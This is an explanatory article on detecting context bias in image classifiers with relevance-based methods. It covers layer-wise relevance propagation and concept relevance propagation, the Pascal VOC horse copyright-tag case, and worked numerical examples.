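# Detecting context bias in image classifiers with concept relevance maximisation

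## Context bias and the parts of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "sofa". Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs, without being told what each class looks like. They can therefore learn to reach the right label by relying on things that usually appear near an object instead of the object itself, which is called context bias.

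A classifier may correctly give "horse" a high score for a photograph of a rider on a horse jumping a hurdle. But the photograph also contains a helmet, boots, a saddle and a striped bar, all of which are more common in pictures with horses than in pictures without them. The score could depend on the animal's head and legs, the rider, the hurdle or some mixture, and we can't tell which from the score because it is a single number. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) opens with almost exactly this picture. The paper's example uses a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, and the model relied partly on a "vertical bar" pattern in the hurdle when it marked out the horse.

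The photograph is also a multi-object scene, meaning it contains objects of several classes the model can name (here "person" and "horse"). That makes the question harder, because the rider's boots are legitimate evidence for "person" but context for "horse".

### From pixels to a score

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network holds a set of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, say three pixels by three, that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. For a unit $j$ with inputs $a_i$ this reads

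$$a_j = g\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big).$$

One filter produces a grid of such values, one for each image position, and this grid is called a channel. Each value is an activation, which is the value a unit takes when an image passes through the network.

Each later layer takes the previous layer's channels as input and repeats the process. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later filters respond to combinations of these earlier features. The grids usually shrink from layer to layer, so a position in a late channel covers a large part of the photograph.

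Many networks then reduce each remaining channel to one number by averaging over positions or taking the maximum. A final layer turns these $D$ numbers, $x_1$ to $x_D$, into class scores by weighted sums. For class $c$, leaving out a constant,

$$y_c = \sum_{d=1}^{D} W_{dc}\,x_d .$$

The result $y_c$ is the logit, the model's raw score for class $c$ before it is converted to a probability. Each class has its own weights $W_{dc}$, while the $x_d$ are the same for all classes.

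Context bias enters this sum through features that respond to things other than the horse. Suppose three of the features respond to manes, riding boots and striped bars, the jumping photograph gives them the values 2, 3 and 1, and their weights for "horse" are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The logit is 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4, and half of it comes from the boots and bars. If the same horse were in an empty field, the logit would drop to 2, and the threshold would determine whether the model still classified the image as "horse". A test set full of show jumping would not reveal this problem.

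Researchers use "concept" to mean the visual pattern that a channel responds to, which a person names after looking at examples. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, for instance, call channel 274 in a late layer of VGG-16, a widely used classifier, "fur". They acknowledge that such names rest on their own reading of the example images. Other researchers hold that a concept corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of several channels. Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as one concept because that gives the finest-grained explanation, and say that their method would extend to directions. Treating each channel as one concept is a working convention that can fail when a channel responds to two unrelated patterns.

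Models differ in their outputs. A single-label classifier converts its logits into probabilities that sum to one, so raising the logit for "horse" lowers the probability of "person". A multi-label classifier converts each logit separately, so both classes can have probabilities near one for the same photograph. An object detector produces a list of boxes, each with four coordinates and a score for every class. A segmentation model produces a map of scores for each class and assigns each pixel to the class with the highest score there.

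Detectors and segmentation models train on annotations that mark where each object is, while multi-label classifiers usually get only a list of the classes present. Such a list does not separate a horse from its rider, so one would expect classifiers to rely more on context. However, measuring context bias in a detector does not show how much a classifier relies on context.

### How context gets into the score

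Some objects often appear together in photographs. Skis usually appear with skiers, and microwaves in kitchens next to refrigerators. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020), a study of multi-label classifiers, reports that the COCO-Stuff dataset has 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors on such images, so a channel that helps will gain weight, whether it responds to the skis or to the skier.

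The absence of a person is much stronger evidence about skis than the presence of one. Suppose half of all images without skis contain a person. Since 99 per cent of images with skis contain one, a person in the picture roughly doubles the odds of skis. The absence of a person cuts the odds by a factor of nearly forty, because only 1.3 per cent of images with skis lack a person, against 50 per cent of the rest. A model that has learned these frequencies will mostly err by missing skis that lie alone in the snow, and much less by reporting skis that aren't there when a person is present. The dependence also runs in one direction, since a high score for skis may require a person in the image, while a high score for "person" hardly depends on skis.

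An older model shows the mechanism clearly because its features have names. Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016), in *Action Classification via Concepts and Attributes*, first trained classifiers for everyday nouns and then recognised actions by a weighted sum of the noun scores. For "holding an umbrella", the five largest weights were on umbrella, rain, handbag, parasol and raincoat. The handbag looked out of place, so they checked the training images and found that many of the people with umbrellas were also carrying handbags. For "riding a horse", the largest weights were on saddle, horse, rider, hoof and jockey. The jockey is a reasonable feature there because the action includes one, but in a classifier for "horse" the same jockey would be context. What counts as context therefore depends on the class and cannot be decided from the pixels alone.

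If co-occurrence causes the bias, changing how training treats the rare images of an object without its usual companion should weaken it. Singh and colleagues tried this by splitting the final features into two halves. On those rare images, they let only one half learn and gave the images extra weight. Recognition of lone objects improved. An independent replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), reproduced the gains on three datasets but found a drop in performance on a fourth. These results are decent evidence that co-occurrence causes the bias. However, Singh and colleagues note that skateboards photographed alone appear from more varied angles than skateboards under riders, so a low score for a lone skateboard may reflect an unusual angle as well as the missing rider.

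Using context is not a fault in itself. People recognise objects in blurred pictures faster when the surroundings fit, and a model may have little other evidence when an object is half hidden. Singh and colleagues' other method trained the model to use separate image regions for an object and its companion. This improved performance on objects that appeared without their companions but sometimes reduced it on ordinary pictures, plausibly because the region around the companion also held useful information. Context does no harm when it adds to evidence from an object that the model could have recognised without it. It also doesn't lower accuracy as long as the same companions appear in every future picture.

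A classifier that relies on context can make two kinds of error when objects that usually appear together are separated. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) illustrates both with a keyboard and a monitor. The paper's multi-label classifier often failed to recognise a keyboard on a desk without a monitor. When a monitor appears alone, a model that relies on context reports a keyboard that isn't there. Failing to find skis pictured on their own is a nuisance in a photo album, but such errors are more serious in driving or medical screening, where the unusual scene is often the one that matters.

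### Two horse classifiers on Pascal VOC

A well-known case of a model giving the right answers for the wrong reasons concerns horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported it, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) took it further. The second title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Both models in the case are long out of use, but the way researchers uncovered it still shapes the field.

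Both papers compare two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. The first is a Fisher vector model, a type that predates deep networks. It converts an image to grey, computes descriptors of local edge patterns at several scales, and compresses each descriptor to 80 numbers. It then compares the descriptors with a vocabulary of 256 typical patterns and records how they deviate from it. The model does this for eight overlapping areas of the picture (the whole, three strips and four quarters) and joins the results into one vector of about 330,000 numbers. For each class, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers. Because each area has its own entries in the vector, a weight can apply to a texture in a particular part of the picture, such as the lower part.

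The second model was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes. The researchers gave it a new last layer with 20 outputs, one per Pascal VOC class, and continued training it on the 2012 edition of the dataset, using ten cropped or mirrored versions of each photograph. The classifier was multi-label, so it could label a picture as both "horse" and "person".

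The network clearly outperformed the Fisher vector model overall on the test set, with a mean average precision of 72.12 per cent against 59.99 per cent. Average precision measures how near the top a class's true members appear when all test images are ranked by their score for that class. The gap was wide for "sheep" (74.04 against 49.58 per cent) but very small for "horse" (81.60 against 80.45 per cent).

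Bach and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compute heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a class score. LRP passes the score back through the model and divides it at each step in proportion to contributions. On a horse photograph, the network's heatmap covered the animal, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap was concentrated almost entirely in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images in the dataset carried such a tag, apparently because they came from the same online picture collection, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

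Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". I think this is stronger evidence than the heatmaps because the researchers changed one thing and measured the response.

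Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the 2019 paper also used an automatic procedure, spectral relevance analysis, to sort them. It shrinks the heatmap of every horse test image to a 20 by 20 grid, links each one to its most similar neighbours, and looks for groups with many links within them and few between them. The Fisher vector model's heatmaps fell into four groups: one centred on horse and rider, two on the copyright tag (one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures), and one on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The network's heatmaps formed a single group.

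Hurdles are closer to context bias in the ordinary sense than the tag is, because a hurdle is a real object in the scene. The evidence that the models use hurdles is weaker, however, because it rests on heatmaps and comparisons between groups of pictures, not on edits that remove the hurdle. Both models recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles, which suggests that both used them. But this comparison is unreliable because horses at a hurdle also tend to face the camera in mid-jump. The network's heatmaps for such pictures highlighted the horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle, which suggests that the network did better because of the pose.

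Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the contrast to the Fisher vector model's fixed picture areas, the small and uniform dataset, and the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test the factors separately. The network also learned a shortcut for "aeroplane", relying partly on the plain blue strips that appeared when the researchers padded sky pictures into squares. Its score fell when they filled the strips with random noise.

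### What a heatmap leaves open

An LRP heatmap is a division of one number. If $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, its share of the chosen class's score $f(x)$, then ideally

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

A pixel's relevance is positive if it supported the class in this image and negative if it counted against it. These values are enough to locate a copyright tag. The tag was small and sat in a corner with nothing else of interest around it, so its location identified the feature.

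For most objects, a heatmap shows where the relevant features are but not what they are. Achtibat and colleagues show a classifier's heatmap for a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a black eye and a red stripe on its head. The head is the most relevant region, but the heatmap does not show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or the eye mattered. Heatmaps for other bird species also nearly always highlight the head or upper body. In another of their examples, a model that estimates age from faces relies on the area around the eyes in all three pictures, but on different features in each. These are large irises for a small child, more visible white of the eye for a young adult, and heavy wrinkles for someone over sixty.

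This happens because many channels respond at the same spot, each passes some relevance down to the pixels there, and the heatmap shows only the total. The automatic sorting of horse heatmaps has the same limitation. It put the same copyright tag into two groups because the tag landed in different places in upright and wide pictures. A plain heatmap can be even less informative for detectors and segmentation models because, as Dreyer and colleagues note, it often resembles the box or mask that the model has already drawn.

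In the jumping photograph, the difficulty is greatest at the rider's knee, where boot leather, a stirrup strap and the horse's flank lie within a few pixels of each other. Relevance for "horse" at that spot indicates context bias if the network responded to the boot, but correct recognition if it responded to the flank. Listing the channels active there does not show which of these happened, because their activations are the same whether the class being explained is "horse" or "person".

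## Why activations cannot say which class a feature serves

A classifier computes its activations before anyone picks a class to explain. A "boot" channel therefore has one activation for the jumping photograph, and the classifier uses it to compute the scores for both "person" and "horse".

An activation measures how strongly a pattern occurs in the image. Context bias concerns how much that pattern added to the score for one class, which also depends on how the later layers process the activation.

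### The most active channels in a picture of a horse

Dreyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a horse, a rider and a hurdle. They show what an analyst would get from activations alone, alongside a heatmap and their own concept-based explanation. The most active channels can belong to any class in the scene, so an analyst who wants to know about the horse may get channels for the rider. They can also belong to no class at all, because a channel may respond to a pattern that later layers don't use.

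The segmentation model in this example has far more outputs than a classifier, but it still computes them all from one set of activations. The example is a single picture, so it does not show how often the most active channels are misleading. But the reasoning also applies to image classifiers, because it depends only on the order in which a network computes its activations and outputs.

The position of an activation doesn't show which class the channel serves. A channel that is active over the rider rather than the horse may still raise the score for "horse". Channel grids are also coarse. In the late convolutional layers of VGG-16, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 14, with one value for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. A block that size can easily cover both the rider's boot and the horse's flank behind it. A channel also responds to every object that shows its pattern,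 which is why activations overstate the use of context when a picture contains several giraffes.

### Two classifiers with the same activations

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, share every layer except the last. For the jumping photograph, the channels "horse head", "rider" and "hurdle" have activations of 4, 6 and 2 in both. The classifiers give these channels different weights for the class "horse". A channel's contribution to the class is its activation times its weight, so the activations alone don't show how much each channel contributes.

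| Channel | Activation | Weight in A | Contribution in A | Weight in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse head | 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Rider | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Hurdle | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Score for "horse" | | | 9.2 | | 9.2 |

Both classifiers give the photograph a score of 9.2, and the rider channel is the most active in both. Yet the rider accounts for 13 per cent of the score in A and 52 per cent in B. The rider and hurdle, which make up the context, together contribute 3.2 in A and 5.2 in B, although the hurdle contributes more in A.

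The difference matters once the objects appear separately. If the same horse stands in an empty field, so that only "horse head" is active, A gives a score of 6 and B a score of 4. If the rider stands next to the hurdle without a horse, A gives 3.2 and B gives 5.2. With a threshold of 5 for "horse", A classifies both pictures correctly and B gets both wrong.

No analysis of activations alone, however sophisticated, can distinguish A from B, because their activations are identical on every possible photograph. The two differ in how much they rely on the rider, so any estimate of that reliance based only on activations would be wrong for at least one of them. The set-up is realistic because developers often keep the layers of a pretrained network fixed and train only a new last layer for their own classes.

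Within one model, the activation alone is also not enough to work out how much a feature adds to each class's score. Suppose A has a second output, "person", with a weight of 1.5 on the rider channel and zero on the other two. The rider channel's activation of 6 then adds 9 to the "person" score and 1.2 to the "horse" score.

### Strong activations that go unused

Every channel in the constructed example added something to the score. Deeper in a network, a strong activation may add nothing at all, as Achtibat and colleagues show with two features that feed a single unit. The unit has a positive weight $w_1$ on the feature $x_1$, a negative weight $w_2$ on the feature $x_2$, and a constant $b$. It applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function that replaces negative values with zero:

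$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b).$$

If the unit itself has relevance $R_y$ for the chosen class, LRP assigns to each feature

$$R_i = \begin{cases}\dfrac{w_i x_i}{w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b}\,R_y & \text{if } y>0,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0$. An image with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 6$ gives a sum of −1, so the ReLU outputs zero and neither feature receives any relevance through the unit, although both are strongly active. An image with the weaker activations $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ gives a sum of 2. If the unit's relevance is also 2, then $x_1$ receives 3 and $x_2$ receives −1. Choosing example images by activation would therefore favour the first image, even though the features affect the prediction only in the second.

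In a real network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would each feed many units. A strongly active feature would be irrelevant only if none of those units passed relevance back to it, or if the positive and negative amounts cancelled out. The example proves that activation and relevance can differ, but finding out how much they differ in practice requires experiments.

Achtibat and colleagues compared activation with relevance in a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. For one channel in an intermediate layer, the correlation between the average activation and the average relevance at each grid position was 0.111, so activation accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in relevance. For a single, strongly active unit, the correlation was 0.547, or about 30 per cent of the variation. Some correlation is expected, since $x_i$ appears in the formula for $R_i$.

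These correlations are limited evidence because they come from one channel of one network. The lower figure is based on a comparison of positions within that channel, not of different channels, so it does not show how often the most active channel in a picture is also the most relevant.

In VGG-16, channel 350 of a late layer had its highest total activation on a picture of an ambulance. On that picture, it ranked only 27th in its layer by relevance, with 0.8 per cent of the total (counting positive and negative relevance alike). The layer has 512 channels, so an equal share would be 0.2 per cent. The channel contributed more than that, but the network still made little use of it, even on the picture that activated it most.

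All of these comparisons take relevance scores as the standard, but those scores could themselves be wrong. A more independent test is to switch channels off and measure the change in the output. Dreyer and colleagues did this with two segmentation models and two object detectors. For 100 randomly chosen predictions, they set channels to zero one after another, starting with either the most active or the most relevant, and scored each order by how far the output fell along the way, with a higher score for a larger fall.

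Ranking by relevance worked better in all four models. In UNet, a segmentation model trained on street scenes, three versions of LRP scored between 4.32 and 4.90, while two activation rankings scored 2.91 and 3.03. In the detector YOLOv6, LRP scored between 1.20 and 1.45, against 0.83 and 1.00 for activation. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting with every channel at zero and restoring them in order. LRP again did better in every model, though in YOLOv6 its weakest version only slightly beat the better activation ranking (1.37 against 1.35).

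Dreyer and colleagues attribute the difference to relevance being specific to an object, which filters out channels that are active because of something else in the picture. Activation also spreads over more channels. To cover 80 per cent of the total, an analyst would have to examine 44 to 68 per cent of the channels with activation and 18 to 53 per cent with LRP, depending on the model and the measure. The comparison did not include an image classifier, so the size of LRP's advantage for classifiers is uncertain.

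### Button filters for laptops and remote controls

Achtibat and colleagues found a striking example in an image classifier, a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They were looking for filters in a late layer that respond to similar things and might therefore be redundant. For each filter, they took a set of reference images and compared its activation grid on each image with the grids of the other filters. Their measure was cosine similarity, which treats two grids as lists of numbers,

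$$\cos(z^q, z^p) = \frac{z^q\cdot z^p}{\lVert z^q\rVert\,\lVert z^p\rVert}.$$

For activations that are never negative, this value is 1 if two filters respond in the same places in the same proportions, and 0 if they never respond in the same place. The researchers averaged it over both filters' reference images and grouped the filters with high averages.

One group contained filters 7, 94, 357 and 446. Its reference images showed laptop and typewriter keys, telephone buttons, round dials and roof shingles, so the common theme seemed to be buttons or small tiles. On a picture of a remote control, all four filters responded along the same diagonal strip. An engineer who relied on activations might well merge them into a single "button" concept.

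The relevance scores showed that the model uses the filters differently. Filters 7 and 94, which represent round buttons, mostly supported "remote control" (positive relevance), while filter 357, which represents the layout of a keyboard, counted against it (negative relevance). For "laptop", the signs were almost exactly reversed. Filter 446 received little or no relevance for either class, even though it responded to the pictures of both. The model uses it mainly for "typewriter keyboard".

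Achtibat and colleagues report that the same reversal occurs when they keep a laptop picture and compute relevance for "remote control" instead. The activations stay the same and only the class changes, so this reversal cannot come from differences between pictures of laptops and pictures of remote controls.

A negative relevance score shows that a filter counted against a class. Activations cannot show this, because after a ReLU they are zero or positive whether the filter raises or lowers the score for "laptop". An analyst who lists the most active filters as the reasons for a prediction may therefore include some that counted against it.

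The case is not an example of context bias, because keys are part of a laptop and the pictures are not multi-object scenes. It also relies on relevance scores for a few example pictures. But it suggests that if a laptop and a remote control were on the same desk, the remote control would probably activate the round-button filters, which would lower the score for "laptop". A list of activations would show only that the scene contained many buttons.

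### Sorting activations by label

Researchers can link channels to a class by sorting pictures by label. For example, they can collect all the pictures labelled "horse", average each channel's activation, and take the channels with the highest averages as the model's features for "horse". Achtibat and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if each picture contains features of the labelled class and nothing else.

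Show-jumping photographs violate that assumption. A "rider" channel will have a high average activation on them whether the model uses it for "horse" or only for "person". In the constructed example, A and B would have identical averages no matter how many pictures an analyst collected. Pictures of a single object can mislead too, since the round-button filters are active on laptops but count against "laptop".

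*VisionLogic* (2025) describes a more refined way of tying activations to classes. It turns each feature's activation into a yes or no by checking whether it passes a threshold, and it sets a separate threshold for each class because the same feature may correspond to different visual concepts in different classes. The method fits each threshold to pictures that the model assigned to the class and in which a separate procedure had selected the feature. For a new picture, it uses only the thresholds of the class that the model predicts.

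Separate thresholds are useful if a channel responds to two patterns and one usually activates it more strongly. But a threshold only tests whether the pattern is present strongly enough, not how much it adds to the score. A rider activation of 6 might pass the threshold for "horse" in both A and B, even though it adds 1.2 to the score in one and 4.8 in the other. *VisionLogic* therefore keeps a numerical explanation alongside the yes-or-no statements.

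### What class weights add

An obvious objection is that an analyst can find which class a feature serves by multiplying the activations by the weights for each class. The constructed example needed only a table of weights, and anyone with access to a model can look those up.

This is correct for a linear last layer. The products $W_{dc}\,x_d$ of class weight and feature value add up to the logit, leaving out the constant, so each one is the exact amount that a feature contributed. LRP gives the same result there. It starts with the logit $y_c$ as the relevance to divide and assigns to feature $d$

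$$R_d = \frac{W_{dc}\,x_d}{y_c}\,y_c = W_{dc}\,x_d .$$

Activation times weight is therefore a relevance score. The objection does not show that activations alone are enough, because multiplying by the weight adds the information about the class that they lack. Weights alone are not enough either, since the rider's weight of 0.8 in B has no effect on a photograph without a rider.

In some networks, the same multiplication also works for positions in the image. Suppose the network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over $N$ positions and then applies the class weights directly. If $A_d(p)$ is the activation of channel $d$ at position $p$, the logit is

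$$y_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p\sum_d W_{dc}\,A_d(p),$$

and each term is the contribution of one channel at one position. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses this to produce coarse heatmaps, and Grad-CAM extends the idea by using gradients. Achtibat and colleagues note that using this approach for individual channels works only at the last convolutional layer, and only when a pooling step over the whole image follows. Even the button filters lie beyond its reach, because VGG-16 has several fully connected layers between its convolutional layers and its class scores. Those filters have no single weight for "laptop".

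A channel further back affects a class score through many later units, and the picture determines which of them are active. In another constructed example, a "leather" channel and a "flank" channel feed two later units:

$$\text{saddle} = \max(0,\ \text{leather} + \text{flank} - 4), \qquad \text{boot} = \max(0,\ \text{leather}).$$

The score for "horse" is the saddle unit's value plus 0.2 times the boot unit's value. In a picture of a rider on a horse, leather and flank both have an activation of 3. The saddle unit then has a value of 2 and the boot unit a value of 3, so the score is 2.6. In a picture of the rider standing alone, leather still has an activation of 3, but flank has an activation of 0. The saddle unit then has a value of 0 and the boot unit still has a value of 3, so the score is 0.6.

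Setting the leather channel to zero lowers the score by 2.6 in the picture with the horse and by 0.6 in the picture without it. The channel's activation, the class and all the weights are the same in both cases. The two cases differ in whether the saddle unit is active, so no fixed table could list the leather channel's weight for "horse".

Switching channels off does not divide the score between them either. In the picture with the horse, switching off the leather channel lowers the score by 2.6, and switching off the flank channel lowers it by 2.0, because the saddle unit needs both. The two drops add up to 4.6, but the score is 2.6. Dividing the score between the channels requires a rule for splitting the saddle unit's contribution, and such a rule has to be applied at every layer between the channels and the score. LRP does this by starting from the score and working backwards.

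## Dividing a class score among concepts

Layer-wise relevance propagation works back from the logit one layer at a time, using the activations that the network stored when it processed the image. Suppose unit $j$ has already received relevance $R_j$. Each unit $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}=a_i w_{ij}$ to it, its activation times the weight between them, and these contributions add up to $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}$. LRP gives each lower unit the same fraction of the relevance as it contributed to the sum, and then adds up what that unit receives from everything above it:

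$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. For each $j$ the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to one, which means that no relevance appears or disappears between layers:

$$\sum_i R_i=\sum_j R_j\sum_i\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}=\sum_j R_j .$$

This property, called conservation, lets an analyst say what percentage of the "horse" score a channel accounts for, whichever layer the channel is in.

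Dividing the score by relevance also avoids double counting in the example with the leather and flank channels. Switching off leather lowered the "horse" score by 2.6 and switching off flank lowered it by 2.0, although the whole score was 2.6. The saddle unit has a relevance of 2, and leather and flank contributed 3 each to it, so each receives 1. Leather also receives the boot unit's 0.6. The totals are 1.6 for leather and 1.0 for flank, which add up to 2.6.

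The saddle unit had a constant of −4, which the formula above leaves out. An analyst could instead treat the constant as another input. Leather and flank would then each receive 3 from the saddle unit and the constant would receive −4, bringing the two channels' totals to 3.6 and 3.0. Both divisions add up to 2.6 once the constant is counted, and the network's arithmetic does not make either one correct, so a relevance score always depends partly on a convention.

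In classifier B from the earlier example, the rider channel had an activation of 6 and added 4.8 to the "horse" score. Suppose two units in the layer below, "boots" and "helmet", supply 4.5 and 1.5 of that activation. The boots unit then receives $4.5/6\times4.8=3.6$ of the relevance and the helmet unit receives 1.2. In classifier A, where the rider's relevance is only 1.2, they receive 0.9 and 0.3. The ratio is three to one in both cases because it depends only on the layers that A and B share. The class being explained determines how much relevance reaches the rider channel, but not how that relevance divides among the units below.

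### Three rules and what each gives up

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If one input contributes 5 and another −4, their sum is 1, and a unit with a relevance of 1 passes on 5 and −4. Repeated over many layers, this produces heatmaps full of large positive and negative specks. Dreyer and colleagues compare three modified rules. Writing $z^+$ for a contribution with negative values replaced by zero, the rules for a unit with a positive sum are

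$$\text{LRP-}\varepsilon:\ \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}R_j,\qquad \text{LRP-}\gamma:\ \frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j+\gamma\sum_i z_{ij}^+}R_j,\qquad \text{LRP-}z^+:\ \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_i z_{ij}^+}R_j .$$

Here is how they divide a relevance of 1 in the case just described:

| Rule | Input contributing 5 | Input contributing −4 | Relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
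| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 2.78 | −1.78 | 0 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ε rule reduces extreme values but does not conserve relevance. ε is usually around one millionth, so the rule stays close to the basic one and remains noisy in deep networks. The γ rule conserves relevance and favours positive contributions by an adjustable amount. As γ grows, the rule approaches the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions.

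The z⁺ rule gives the smoothest heatmaps, but it omits evidence against a class. If an analyst starts from a positive score and uses z⁺ at every layer, no channel can receive negative relevance. The round-button filters that counted against "laptop" would then look irrelevant or even mildly supportive.

Most analysts of classifiers therefore mix rules. They often use ε for the fully connected layers near the output and γ or z⁺ for the convolutional layers, and in the first layer they spread each unit's relevance evenly over its inputs. Dreyer and colleagues used z⁺ in all convolutional layers for most of their heatmaps, and γ for those from YOLOv6. Different rules can give different percentages for the same rider in the same photograph, so a percentage for context means little without the rule used to calculate it.

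### Following one concept at a time

An ordinary LRP heatmap mixes the relevance from all channels. Concept relevance propagation separates them by blocking every channel in a layer except the ones the analyst has chosen. The method rests on a simple property of LRP: the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ depend only on the activations and weights, so relevance passes down in strict proportion to what arrives from above. An analyst can therefore group the units of a layer by channel, send each group's relevance down separately, and add up the results to recover the ordinary heatmap. If $y$ is the class and $c$ runs over the channels of one layer, then

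$$R_i(x\mid y)=\sum_c\ \sum_{j\in c}\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j(x\mid y)=\sum_c R_i(x\mid y,c).$$

Keeping only some terms of this sum gives CRP. Achtibat and colleagues write it with a condition set $\theta$, a list of the outputs and channels that relevance may pass through:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta\cup\theta_l)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\Big(\sum_{c\in\theta_l}\delta_{jc}\Big)R_j(x\mid\theta).$$

Here $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is 1 for units in the chosen channels of layer $l$ and 0 for all others. In layers where the analyst sets no condition, all relevance passes through. Choosing a class such as "horse" is also a condition, because it blocks every other output. A program can apply all the conditions in a single backward pass by multiplying the relevance in each layer by a mask of ones and zeros.

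Channels in the same layer combine like a logical OR. In classifier B, choosing "rider" and "hurdle" keeps relevance of 4.8 and 0.4, for a total of 5.2, which is everything the context added. Conditions in different layers combine like a logical AND. Choosing "rider" and, one layer down, "boots" keeps only the relevance that passes through both, which is 3.6. If the boots unit also fed the horse head channel, the relevance passing through that connection would be excluded. The AND applies to routes through the network, not to whether two things appear together in the photograph.

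The ordinary heatmap of the Northern Flicker showed that the classifier relied on the bird's head and body, but not which features it used there. Using the method, Achtibat and colleagues found that the most relevant channels included two for dots, one for red spots and one for black eyes. The dotted texture on the torso mattered most for the prediction, although the head stood out most in the ordinary heatmap.

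An analyst can also trace a channel's relevance to the channels below it by summing the relevance that passes between each pair of channels over all positions. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a channel in VGG-16 that they call "animal on branch", using a picture of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. Part of the relevance came from channels for horizontal wood and brown, knobby surfaces, and part from channels for colourful feathers and threads. The channel therefore combines the bird with its perch, so it would be wrong to label it as only object or only context, but separate channels one layer down represent the two parts. The example uses a single picture, so it does not show how many channels are mixed in this way.

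### Starting from a logit, a box or a mask

The conditions control where relevance can go, but the analyst must also decide where it starts. In a classifier it starts at one logit. If $f_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ and $y$ is the class to explain, the output layer $L$ receives

$$R^{L}_{c}=\delta_{cy}\,f_c(x).$$

A classifier produces only one "horse" logit for a photograph of two horses, and both animals contribute to it. An analyst can add up the relevance around the left-hand horse, but the total shows only where the evidence was, not which horse it supported. A hurdle in that area might have been evidence for either horse.

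A detector gives each horse its own box and its own scores. L-CRP, the version of CRP that Dreyer and colleagues developed for detectors and segmentation models, starts at the class score of a chosen box $k$:

$$R^{L}_{(b,c)}=\delta_{bk}\,\delta_{cy}\,f_c(x).$$

This separates the two horses. The box's four coordinates receive no relevance at the start, so the explanation covers why the model classified the box's contents as a horse, but not why it placed the box there.

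For a segmentation model, L-CRP places a 1 at every pixel $(p,q)$ where the chosen class has the highest score:

$$R^{L}_{(p,q,c)}=\delta_{cy}\,\mathbf 1\big[\,y=\arg\max_k f_{(p,q,k)}(x)\,\big].$$

Every pixel in the mask counts equally, however confident the model was about it. The relevance to divide is therefore the number of pixels in the mask, whereas in a detector it is a score, so raw totals from the two kinds of model are not comparable. Two horses normally share one mask because the model labels pixels by class, not by animal. But the analyst can set the starting values to zero outside a chosen region, as Dreyer and colleagues did to explain only the wheels of a bus. The same method would isolate one horse if the analyst knew where it was.

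This makes a detector's explanations of context bias more specific than a classifier's. They can show that a rider contributed to the detection of the particular horse he sits on, while a classifier's can show only that he contributed to the prediction that there is a horse somewhere in the picture.

### Flipping and inserting concepts in four models

The switching-off test in which relevance outperformed activation can also be used to compare the LRP rules with each other and with plain gradients. Dreyer and colleagues ran it on two segmentation models, UNet (trained on CityScapes) and DeepLabV3+ (trained on Pascal VOC 2012), and on two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 (both trained on MS COCO 2017).

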